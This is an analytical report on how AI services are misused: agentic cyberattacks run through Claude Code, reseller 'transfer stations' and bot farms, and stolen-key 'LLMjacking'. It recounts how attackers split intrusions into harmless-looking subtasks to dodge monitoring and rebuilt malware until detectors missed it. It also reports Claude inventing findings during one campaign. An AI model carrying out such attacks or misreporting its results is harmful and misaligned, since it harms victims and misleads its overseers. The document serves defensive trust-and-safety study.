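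Anthropic argues that users who openly state malicious intent are usually unsophisticated, since capable ones know that the provider is looking for it. If that's right, a safeguard that depends on stated intent will mostly catch the less capable offenders. It will also catch some people who are joking or writing fiction.

Users may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A provider that correctly judged such a researcher to be honest would still be helping a weapons programme. In such cases the user's employer matters more than the user's honesty, which is one reason Anthropic wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted-access programmes.

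A provider can also decide how much harm to risk without knowing each user's intent. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who ask about help-desk fraud is a thief. Refusing them all would turn away 999 honest people to hinder one thief, who could probably find the same information in a newspaper. Refusing at the same ratio would be much easier to justify if the answer could help someone kill thousands of people. Anthropic's biology classifier works in roughly this way, blocking some legitimate research on the most dangerous subjects and allowing most other research.

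### How much the model adds

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the additional harm an actor does with AI, beyond what the same actor would have done without it. It looks for gains in speed, scale and depth. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the actor would have done without AI. An operator who lost access to Claude might hire more people, switch to another model, do less or give up.

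The dating studio employed people to do some of the same work as Claude, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Someone who sent one message a minute for eight hours every day would send 6,720 in two weeks. At that rate, Claude did the work of about 350 full-time writers, if the 2.36 million messages are only those the personas sent. This rough estimate suggests that the studio couldn't have run the network in this form with a small staff.

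In other cases, the labour saved is harder to measure. A Chinese operation that collects intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, it is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to engineer a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks.

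Gains in depth are rarer and probably more important, because they let people do work they couldn't do before. The clearest example is an operator aligned with the Chinese government who spoke no Arabic but used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and played the role of an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deception for mistakes. It refused several of the operator's other requests, including some for covert interrogation. The operator could have hired an interpreter, but would have had to trust another person with the operation.

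In the second biology case, Anthropic judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. That is plausible, since the two models involved were weak. But Anthropic also presents the case as evidence that its classifiers work, and nobody outside the company can check its judgment against the logs.

Providers and outside researchers mostly describe language models as making a modest contribution to influence operations. Antoniuk reports that, according to OpenAI, the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* adds that the tools helped the operators write more fluently. Linvill thinks this mattered a good deal to the Iranians, who would have struggled a few years ago to write articles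 that legitimate outlets would publish. His view is compatible with a modest contribution overall if the method was old and fluent English had been the main obstacle to using it.

Providers sometimes have evidence of how a harmful project turned out. A group in northern Yemen used several Claude instances in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

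## Agentic misuse

An agent is a language model that works in a loop towards a goal. It plans a step, calls a tool to carry it out, reads the result and decides what to do next. It may repeat this hundreds of times before anyone looks at the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes agents as needing only occasional human input. Claude Code, the agent in most of the cases below, is made for programmers and can edit files and run commands on a computer.

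Agentic misuse is the use of an LLM agent to carry out an attack. The model's own commands reach the victim's systems, whereas other harmful users may want only advice or text that a person then uses elsewhere. The category doesn't include honest customers whose agents are hijacked by indirect prompt injection.

### The documented cases

Anthropic gives each group it tracks a code that starts with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The table lists four of these groups and the breach of Mexican government agencies, which outside investigators documented.

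| Operation | Operators | Scale | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, disclosed August 2025 | One extortionist | At least 17 organisations in a month | Set the goals and preferred methods |
| GTG-1002, detected September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Chose targets, made four to six key decisions per campaign |
| Mexican breach, December 2025 to February 2026 | Probably one person, unidentified | Nine government agencies | Wrote 1,088 prompts |
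| GTG-20006, disclosed September 2026 | Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Chose targets, refined the automated workflows |
| GTG-10007, disclosed September 2026 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Built the tools, read the results, joined in some intrusions |

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, then threatened to publish it. Claude Code worked inside the victims' networks, helped decide which data to take, and analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay. Claude also wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

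GTG-1002 targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The operators approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

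The Mexican case is better documented because the company Gambit Security recovered material from servers the attacker controlled. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that the 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse what Claude had collected, then used that analysis to give Claude new tasks. Lee attributes about 75 percent of the commands run on the victims' machines to Claude, and counts ten government bodies where Gambit counts nine.

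Live Science reports that the stolen records covered 195 million identities. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total probably includes duplicates or people who have died. Live Science also attributes the breach to a small group rather than one person.

One of the attacker's targets was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from that intrusion. Its report *AI in the Breach* says the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude recognised on its own that one server could lead to the utility's control systems and rated it a valuable target. The attempt to get in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the controls.

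GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and drone manufacturers. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation. The group used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. Defenders normally slow an attacker down by learning to recognise its tools, and this automation lets the attacker recover with much less effort.

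GTG-10007 probably worked from Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Its operators ran "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided a job among many others working in parallel. One continuous workflow found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment in a month. Another 13 agents collected documents on a schedule without supervision.

### Doubts about the first claims of autonomy

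Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 met with considerable disbelief. The security researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a wider suspicion that Anthropic had understated the role humans played.

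Anthropic also corrected its announcement the day after publishing it, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That rate is still too fast for a person, but far lower than first reported.

Academics who spoke to Live Science for *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted that the campaign had happened but disagreed about how to describe it. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described "a hybrid model", with people supervising the critical decisions, and said ordinary scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the autonomy was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but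 thought the AI's role in coordinating them was new.

Part of this dispute is about what the percentage measures. In the example of one to four hours of machine work, the operator supplied only 3 or 4 percent of the working time, assuming that the shorter human and machine times go together, as do the longer ones. Anthropic estimates that people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the effort across the whole campaign. If only the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal are counted, the human share is nearly all of the work. All three measures can be true of the same operation, so "80 to 90 percent automated" doesn't reliably show whether the operators could have left it to run unattended.

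Evidence from the Mexican breach answers the objection about evidence, at least for that kind of attack, because Gambit's material came from the attacker's servers rather than a provider's logs. Dragos concluded from this material that Claude was the "primary technical executor". The material also shows that the attacker was fairly busy, writing a new prompt for about every five commands, but it doesn't verify Anthropic's figures for GTG-1002.

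Dragos found known techniques carried out much faster, but no new ones. It warns against hype about AI that can attack infrastructure autonomously, which it has not seen in its own investigations. The September 2026 cases include longer stretches without supervision, but the evidence for that again comes mostly from Anthropic. Microsoft described one of GTG-20006's methods in July 2026, which supports the account of the spying more than that of the automation.

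### A separate class, or harmful use with more autonomy

The best evidence on agentic misuse comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

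Much of the evidence counts against treating agentic misuse as a separate class. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted existing categories. Four in five accounts misused Claude Code, so using an agent didn't set an attacker apart, and accounts that used only a chat window or the API had similar risk scores. The cases Anthropic describes also range, with no obvious break, from attackers who asked Claude for engineering help, to those who directed each step, to those who left agents running for days. The extortionist had Claude both break into networks and write threatening letters, so that person's work would fall into two classes.

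The argument for a separate class rests largely on GTG-1002. That group received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to orchestration, since the group built software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and choose the next step itself. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration of this kind. However, the score is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm, so an operation that hands most of its work to a model will score highly partly because of how the score is defined.

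A better reason to keep agentic misuse as a separate class is that the provider can stop an attack while it is going on. When an agent breaks into a company, the session may contain the company's name and the stolen data. When a fraudster takes a fake bank message out of a chat window, the harm happens later and the provider may never learn who the victim was. Anthropic spent ten days mapping GTG-1002's campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. That work requires a faster response than reviewing scam messages does, and different skills, even though Lee sends both classes to the same trust and safety team.

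Agentic misuse seems worth treating as a separate category if it is defined by what the model did, not by which product the attacker used. Someone who has Claude Code write malicious software and then runs it without the model's help is a harmful user. If the model's tool calls reach the victim, the case is agentic misuse. Iyer and colleagues make a similar distinction in their grid of attacks.

Many of the 832 accounts would probably count as harmful use under this test. Of these, 560 used AI to develop malicious software, while only 54 used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The counts are only a rough guide, because an attacker can ask for advice about moving through a network and then type the commands themselves.

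The label is also a poor measure of severity. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and reports that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. GTG-10007's 13 unsupervised agents, by contrast, gathered publicly accessible material.

### What an attacking agent looks like in the logs

Speed is the easiest sign to measure. At its peak, GTG-1002 sent several requests a second, whereas the person in Lee's sample of benign use paused for about 23 seconds between requests. Sessions also contain many tool calls. The Mexican attacker's sessions averaged 156 commands from about 32 prompts. In GTG-1002's traffic, Claude also took in large amounts of data and wrote little text, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was sorting stolen files rather than explaining anything to a reader.

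Attackers' agents also save notes between sessions. GTG-10007 saved lists of targets, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each session could continue from the last. Claude similarly kept track of GTG-1002's campaigns over several days. This is a problem for a provider that judges one session at a time, because a session can open with a routine instruction to continue work whose purpose the attacker may have explained days earlier.

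GTG-1002's software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained pattern of activity.

The order of an agent's actions can reveal misuse that no single action shows. The detector that Yu, Guo and colleagues tested in simulation checks whether the chosen tool suits the request, how many of the last three actions used a high-risk tool, and how soon the agent sends something out after reading a sensitive file. A provider can compute such signals before the next tool call runs. However, they are designed to protect an agent from manipulation. An attacker who owns the agent may give it a request that matches the tools it uses, which the first check would not flag.

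### Coding agents and authorised testers

A legitimate coding agent has nearly all of these features. Suppose a company leaves one running overnight to rewrite a large program in another programming language. The agent reads thousands of files, writes little to people, saves notes for the next session, and hands parts of the job to other agents. It may also send several requests a second. A limit on speed or on the number of tool calls would interrupt this customer as readily as it would interrupt a spy.

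The systems an agent accesses are a more useful clue. A coding agent mostly works on its owner's files and test machines, while GTG-1002's agents targeted about 30 organisations unconnected to the customer. But many legitimate programs also contact other companies' servers, and a server's address doesn't show whether its owner has agreed to a security test.

The target's agreement may be the only difference between an attacker and a penetration tester. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to spend a weekend trying to break into its network. The firm's agent maps the network, looks for weaknesses, gets in, and copies a few records as proof. An extortionist's agent might do exactly the same up to that point. The tools would match too, since GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source software made for security testing. It also had Claude document everything it found, as a tester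 would for a client.

The hospital's contract lists the systems the firm may attack and the permitted dates. The provider normally doesn't have that contract, and attackers know it. The 2025 extortionist claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts, and GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms. The Mexican attacker's bug bounty story served the same purpose. If the provider believed such claims, it would stop few attackers, but rejecting them all would turn away many of the people who find weaknesses before criminals do.

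Actions after the break-in can distinguish the extortionist from a security tester. A tester has little reason to copy an entire patient database and none to write a ransom note. The extortionist's requests for "profit plans" to make money from each victim would have been hard to explain as a security test, but by that stage the data had already been taken.

Checking users beforehand avoids some of this delay. Anthropic uses its Cyber Verification Program for higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, so that security professionals can keep using its models for defence. Verification establishes that a customer does security work, but not that they have permission to test a particular target, so a verified tester could still attack a company that never hired them. For the riskiest work, it would make sense to ask the target's owner to confirm permission as well.

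Even a genuine payment from the target can mislead a provider, because payment for one bug report doesn't authorise everything else the user does to that target. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If the claim is true, the attacker could show a provider real receipts for reporting flaws to those companies.

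### Why sophistication no longer identifies the attacker

Investigators used to treat a complicated operation as a sign of a government or a large criminal organisation, because few others could afford the specialists. AI agents now do much of the specialists' work, so complexity is weaker evidence of a well-funded team. Two of GTG-10007's operators were studying at a university in Hunan, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive security. A lone French-speaking activist using stolen API keys broke into at least 14 of 42 political and related targets in Europe.

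The study of banned accounts supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. That gap is too small to help much in judging an individual attacker's skill. Guru and colleagues also found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. The Monterrey case shows how this can happen, since Claude supplied the knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker had not shown.

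Investigators still have other clues, such as whom an attacker chooses, what they do with the stolen data, and which languages and servers they use. GTG-20006's interest in Ukrainian officials and drone technology is better evidence of its likely sponsor than the quality of its software. These clues can also be ambiguous. GTG-10007 collected material that matched the priorities of a state intelligence service, but its hands-on intrusions concentrated on victims in China, and Anthropic doesn't identify anyone who gave the students orders.

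The comparison also covers only attackers who got caught. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its review came to light through the attacker's own mistakes or a provider's monitoring, never through the victims' defences, because commands run by AI look much like those of a skilled person. An attacker who makes fewer mistakes and runs a model on private hardware would not come to light in either way. The evidence that skill no longer matters may therefore leave out the most skilled attackers.

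## Bot farms and the resale of access

A bot farm here means a group of fake or automated accounts on the provider's own service that one operator controls. The operator may use the accounts directly, as Alibaba did to copy Claude, or sell access to them. Accounts belong in this category because of who controls them and how they were created, regardless of what the requests are about.

### Bots on social media

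The term "bot farm" also often refers to fake accounts on social media. A language model may write their posts, but all of that text can come from a single ordinary account with the model's provider.

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) studied a network of this kind on Twitter. They searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase from ChatGPT's refusals that careless operators had posted by accident, and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three quarters seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites, so the researchers collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of them.

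These accounts used stolen selfies, followed one another and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Any two of them were about 12 times as likely to exchange replies as two accounts in a comparison group. Software for detecting machine-written text couldn't reliably tell them from people, but their coordination made them identifiable.

The operator of the 1,140 Twitter bots may have used only one OpenAI account. The bots had posted about 150 tweets each, or roughly 170,000 in total, and more than a third of their recent tweets were retweets or quotes. The operator could easily have generated the rest through one API account. If so, the operator was a harmful user and not a bot farm in the sense used here.

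The two problems also need different data. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tests detectors that take a Twitter profile and its tweets as input, which a model provider normally doesn't have. Some operators run both kinds of fleet. The studio behind the fake dating apps ran thousands of personas for its customers, and Anthropic also found that the studio accessed Claude through a fleet of throwaway accounts, most of them tied to Chinese proxy networks.

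### Why anyone needs thousands of accounts

The simplest reason to create accounts in bulk is to collect free credit. In July 2026 Amazon offered new cloud customers $100 to spend on AI services, including Claude, and another $100 for completing certain tasks, according to *free tokens for sale*, a report by Okta, which sells sign-in software. A service called Poison Claude pooled accounts with this credit and charged its 881 users 5 to 15 percent of the official price. At an AI video company that offered free trials, Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) says these attempts took place in a single month, an average of about 420 per address.

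Resellers also need more accounts as they gain customers, because each subscription has a usage cap. A $200 monthly subscription to Claude buys far more use than $200 spent through the API, so resellers divide one subscription among several customers and give each an hourly quota.

Many customers turn to resellers because providers block their region. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in mainland China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies anywhere that are more than half owned by businesses based in a blocked region. Some people get around the block with a VPN and a foreign phone number, but *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Anthropic often suspends their accounts without warning. A reseller takes on that risk for its customers, because it can move them to another account when the provider bans the first.

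### How the resellers work

In China, these resellers are called transfer stations. A customer changes one setting so that their software sends requests to the reseller's server outside China, and pays in yuan through an ordinary payment app. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) found that the usual price was one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens. Some sellers charge much less. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) found a package that gave $3,333 of Claude credit for 425 yuan (roughly $60).

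Few businesses run the whole operation. Account merchants register accounts in bulk, other companies supply foreign phone numbers for the sign-up checks, and card dealers arrange payment. The transfer station buys from them and sells to developers, companies and smaller resellers. According to Qian, an operator can set up a replacement within hours of a ban because the suppliers and customers remain. Willison (2026) notes that most relays spread requests across a pool of accounts using free, open-source programs that also have legitimate uses.

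The largest fleet that Anthropic has described had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts running at once. It mixed requests from companies distilling Claude with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. The number of such services is unclear. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of over 10,800 in its summary, though this and the 80,000 in the headline may be counts of different things.

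In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Resellers responded by paying real people to open accounts. Cheng interviewed a 24-year-old for *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* who earned about a dollar for opening an account and buying a subscription, using an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. A student estimated she had recruited about 20 others. Neither knew who would use the accounts.

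An identity check can't expose such an account as fake, because a real person passes it. A broker may also sell each account to a different buyer, in which case the accounts share an origin but no longer a controller.

The reseller's server handles every prompt and answer, so the operator can save them. Chinese developers told Qian that resellers sold access cheaply to attract customers and made their real profit by selling the customers' conversations. In May, Qian could not verify that operators did this systematically. Anthropic's September report strengthens the claim because it found that operators often save conversations without their customers' knowledge, and SenseTime's purchases show that buyers exist. The report doesn't establish how many resellers sell conversations.

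### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

A reseller can charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, then tested three popular ones. To check which model was answering, they sent a fixed set of questions and compared the replies with those of known models. Of 24 combinations of model and reseller, 11 failed this check. For example, the model that two resellers sold as "GPT-5" most resembled a small open Chinese model.

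Testing errors probably explain few of these failures, because the method wrongly failed only 3 percent of honest services in trials with known models. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company. A seller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that swap, so not every mismatch is a case of a seller substituting a cheaper model.

In the study's most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. Qian cites the drop as evidence that the resellers swapped in other models. However, all three resellers' versions were identified as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one was a loose match. The resellers may have changed the model's settings or altered its answers, but Zhang and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

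Buyers can now run a similar check for less than five US cents. The method that Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, devised asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models have favourites, so 250 such requests give a pattern that the buyer can compare with the official service's. The method can also estimate how often a reseller uses a substitute if it does so for only some requests. For any one choice,

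relay = (1 − π) × official + π × substitute

where each term is how often that source makes the choice, and π is the share of requests that go to the substitute. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 60 percent of trials, the substitute in 20 percent and the relay in 50 percent. Then π is 0.25, so a quarter of requests went to the substitute.

A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a hidden system prompt can change a model's favourites. A dishonest reseller could also pass by recognising the test and sending only those requests to the real model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller that passes once may fail later. According to Qian, resellers may also increase the number of tokens a customer pays for, perhaps sometimes deliberately.

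Besides giving poor answers, a dishonest relay can attack people who use coding agents. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 relays in which nine inserted malicious tool calls into the model's replies and 18 abused passwords or keys that passed through them. Tool calls run on the customer's own computer, so an honest buyer can be attacked without the provider seeing it.

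### What a fleet looks like in the logs

A single account in a fleet may look normal. Moonshot's accounts each relayed only a few requests a day, and most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The accounts in one of Alibaba's pools used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. Many honest people use one of these tools to protect their privacy.

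The evidence is stronger across a group of accounts than in a single account. Accounts may have registered minutes apart, share a device or payment card, or start and stop activity at the same times. A provider can treat each shared attribute as a link between two accounts and then look for groups of linked accounts. The example below uses five invented accounts.

| Account | Registered | Network address | Device | Payment card |
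|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March, 09:00 | Address 1 | Phone 1 | Card 1 |
| B | 3 March, 09:04 | Address 2 | Phone 1 | Card 2 |
| C | 3 March, 09:09 | Address 3 | Laptop 1 | Card 2 |
| D | 3 March, 11:30 | Address 1 | Laptop 2 | Card 3 |
| E | 12 January | Address 1 | Laptop 3 | Card 4 |

Accounts A and B share a phone, and B and C share a card, which puts all three in one group even though A and C have no device, address or card in common. Their registration times support the link. But A, D and E share an address, so a rule that accepts any match would treat all five accounts as one fleet.

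The provider can reduce this error by giving more weight to rare attributes. One simple weight is

w = log₁₀(N / n)

where N is the number of accounts on the service and n is the number that have the attribute. Suppose the service has a million accounts, 5,000 of which have used Address 1 because it belongs to a university. The shared address then has a weight of 2.3, while a phone or card that appears on only two accounts has a weight of 5.7. If a link requires a weight of at least 4, A, B and C stay together and D and E drop out.

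Setting the threshold takes judgement, and one that suits one service may not suit another. Yang and Menczer make a similar point about social media, where grouping accounts by similarity can be very precise in a particular case but tends not to carry over to others. A single wrong link can also cause many accounts to be grouped wrongly. If D had once borrowed Card 2 from a friend, D would be counted as part of the fleet, and so would anyone who shared a laptop with D.

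Switching between accounts may be a better sign of resale than any of these attributes. Qian notes that resellers often move a customer from one account to another, which wastes tokens because the provider can no longer reuse its stored copy of the earlier conversation. An API request normally includes that conversation, so the provider could look for long, identical histories that begin on one account and continue on another. A person with separate work and home accounts might occasionally do this, but would be unlikely to do it across dozens of accounts.

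### Offices, universities and mobile networks

The weights in the example can give misleading results for offices. Suppose a company hires 30 people who start on the same Monday. That morning they open accounts from one address, on identical laptops, and pay with the company's card. Their use then starts at nine and stops at lunch. Adding up the weights would count these similarities as separate unlikely coincidences, even though they all result from having the same employer. A company card shared by 30 accounts is also rare enough to pass the threshold on its own.

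If a university lecturer asks a class of 200 to open accounts and try the same exercise, the accounts may share a network address and registration date and send similarly worded requests. But the students use their own devices, and their requests will probably diverge once the class ends. A provider that waits a few days before acting would avoid mistaking many such classes for bot farms, though it would also give real bot farms those days to operate.

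On mobile networks, thousands of phones may share one public address, and a phone's address can change during the day. Using the same address an hour apart is therefore little evidence that two people are connected. Residential proxies create a similar problem by sending a fleet's traffic through the connections of uninvolved people, so Okta warns that blocking those addresses is risky.

Paid account-openers can lead the provider to make the opposite error and miss links that exist. Each Indonesian recruit has a separate identity and may use a separate phone. The brokers supply the payment cards, which could still connect the accounts, but a careful broker can buy a new virtual card for each account.

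### A reseller for students in a blocked country

Suppose a reseller runs 300 accounts for 2,000 customers in China, nearly all of them students and software developers. The customers in this example are realistic. Qian lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the buyers, and most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues found worked in places such as China. One buyer in Cheng's report runs a company with four employees.

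The 300 accounts are a bot farm whatever the customers ask, because the reseller controls them all, opened them under false pretences, and breaks the provider's rules on resale and regions. A student in Shanghai who has one account and a VPN breaks the same regional rule but does not run a bot farm.

Customers are harder to classify than resellers. Those who know about the block are deliberately breaking the provider's rules, which makes them adversarial users under the usual definition. Others may not know, since Kirk notes that many resellers' websites look professional enough to pass for legitimate businesses. Zhang and colleagues do not consider using such services misconduct in itself, because researchers in blocked regions may have no official alternative. It seems fairest to call the reseller adversarial and judge the customers by what they do with the model.

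The provider still has reasons to object to a fleet whose customers are mostly harmless. The reseller may be spending free credit meant for others, and the people who lent their faces and documents may be harmed later. Qian warns that criminals could reuse the same material to open fraudulent bank accounts. The provider also can't tell which customers are harmless, because it receives the reseller's address instead of theirs. If one of the 2,000 customers asks for help with a weapon, the provider can refuse the request and ban the account that sent it, but the reseller can then move that customer and any students who shared the account to another one.

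## Credential abuse

Credential abuse is the use of a model through someone else's API key, login or cloud account without that person's permission. Security researchers often call it LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which intruders use a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Some of the accounts in a reseller's pool are genuine accounts whose owners don't know that strangers are using them. A bot farm's accounts, by contrast, are fake or come from people who agreed to open them for a broker. In Lee's simulation, one adversarial campaign in ten is credential abuse.

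### Access without permission

Sysdig, the cloud security company that coined the term LLMjacking, also applies it to the use of exposed servers, which accept requests from anyone on the internet. If such a server runs an open model on its owner's hardware, the owner loses computing time but no provider is involved. Other servers forward requests to a commercial provider and attach the owner's key. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the servers running one popular program had live keys for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A stranger who uses one of these servers never sees the key but still spends the owner's money, so it makes sense to count this as credential abuse.

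Use of a key can also become unauthorised when permission ends, for example if a contractor keeps using a client's key after a project is over. The requests may look the same as before, so the provider can't know they are unauthorised unless the client reports it. If an employee uses the company's key for a private project, that is for the employer to handle, because it gave the employee the key.

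### The first reports and Storm-2139

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for Sysdig in May 2024, described the first documented case. Intruders broke into a system through an unpatched flaw, stole its cloud credentials and tested whether they worked on ten AI services. They ran no real prompts during these tests, but they did check whether the account recorded prompts. Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that lets many customers use a shared pool of stolen credentials without seeing them.

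To estimate the worst case for a victim, Brucato used Amazon's limits and prices for Claude 2, then a current model:

500 × $0.016 × 1,440 × 4 = $46,080 a day

Amazon allowed 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average of $0.016 per thousand. The calculation assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance in four regions all day. Later in 2024, Sysdig raised its estimate of the potential cost to more than $100,000 a day for attacks using Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model, according to CyberInsider.

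By early 2025, operators of these proxies were trying to keep each victim's bill small. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a proxy that pooled 55 stolen DeepSeek keys, along with keys for other services, so that no single owner would notice much extra use. People used such proxies to generate sexual images, write school essays, or get around national bans on ChatGPT.

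In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, accusing it of using customers' leaked credentials to reach the Azure OpenAI service, bypassing its safeguards and selling access. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It divided the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who generated forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Those users also fit the harmful-use class, but someone who uses a stolen key to write a school essay does not.

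### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security documented a marketplace that sold unauthorised access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the official price. They had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated badly secured AI servers. Automated scanners found the decoy, and computers linked to the marketplace usually tested it two to eight hours later.

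The honeypot recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 sessions a day, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days average 875 a day. Their average would be correct for a 36-day period. Lee repeats both the 972 average and the 40-day period.

A more important limitation is that the sessions came from several groups. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems, with no confirmed link to the marketplace. The decoy also imitated servers with little or no protection, so the total is better evidence of how often attackers try open servers than of how often they steal keys.

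### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's September report describes thefts of real keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took AI keys during several break-ins. Anthropic tracks these affiliates as GTG-50014. They used one of the keys for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity company, continued an attack on a non-profit, and worked on the stolen-card shop disguised as a French police website.

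GTG-50029, a lone activist who attacked European political organisations, worked for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated requests among the keys so that the requests mixed with the owners' own traffic. In one break-in, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also built a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement.

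GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what appeared to be cheap access to Claude. It passed its customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers. The customers were victims of theft, even though some may have known that buying from a reseller broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's logs would contain only what the buyers of the stolen logins did later, because the customers' own requests had gone to the other model.

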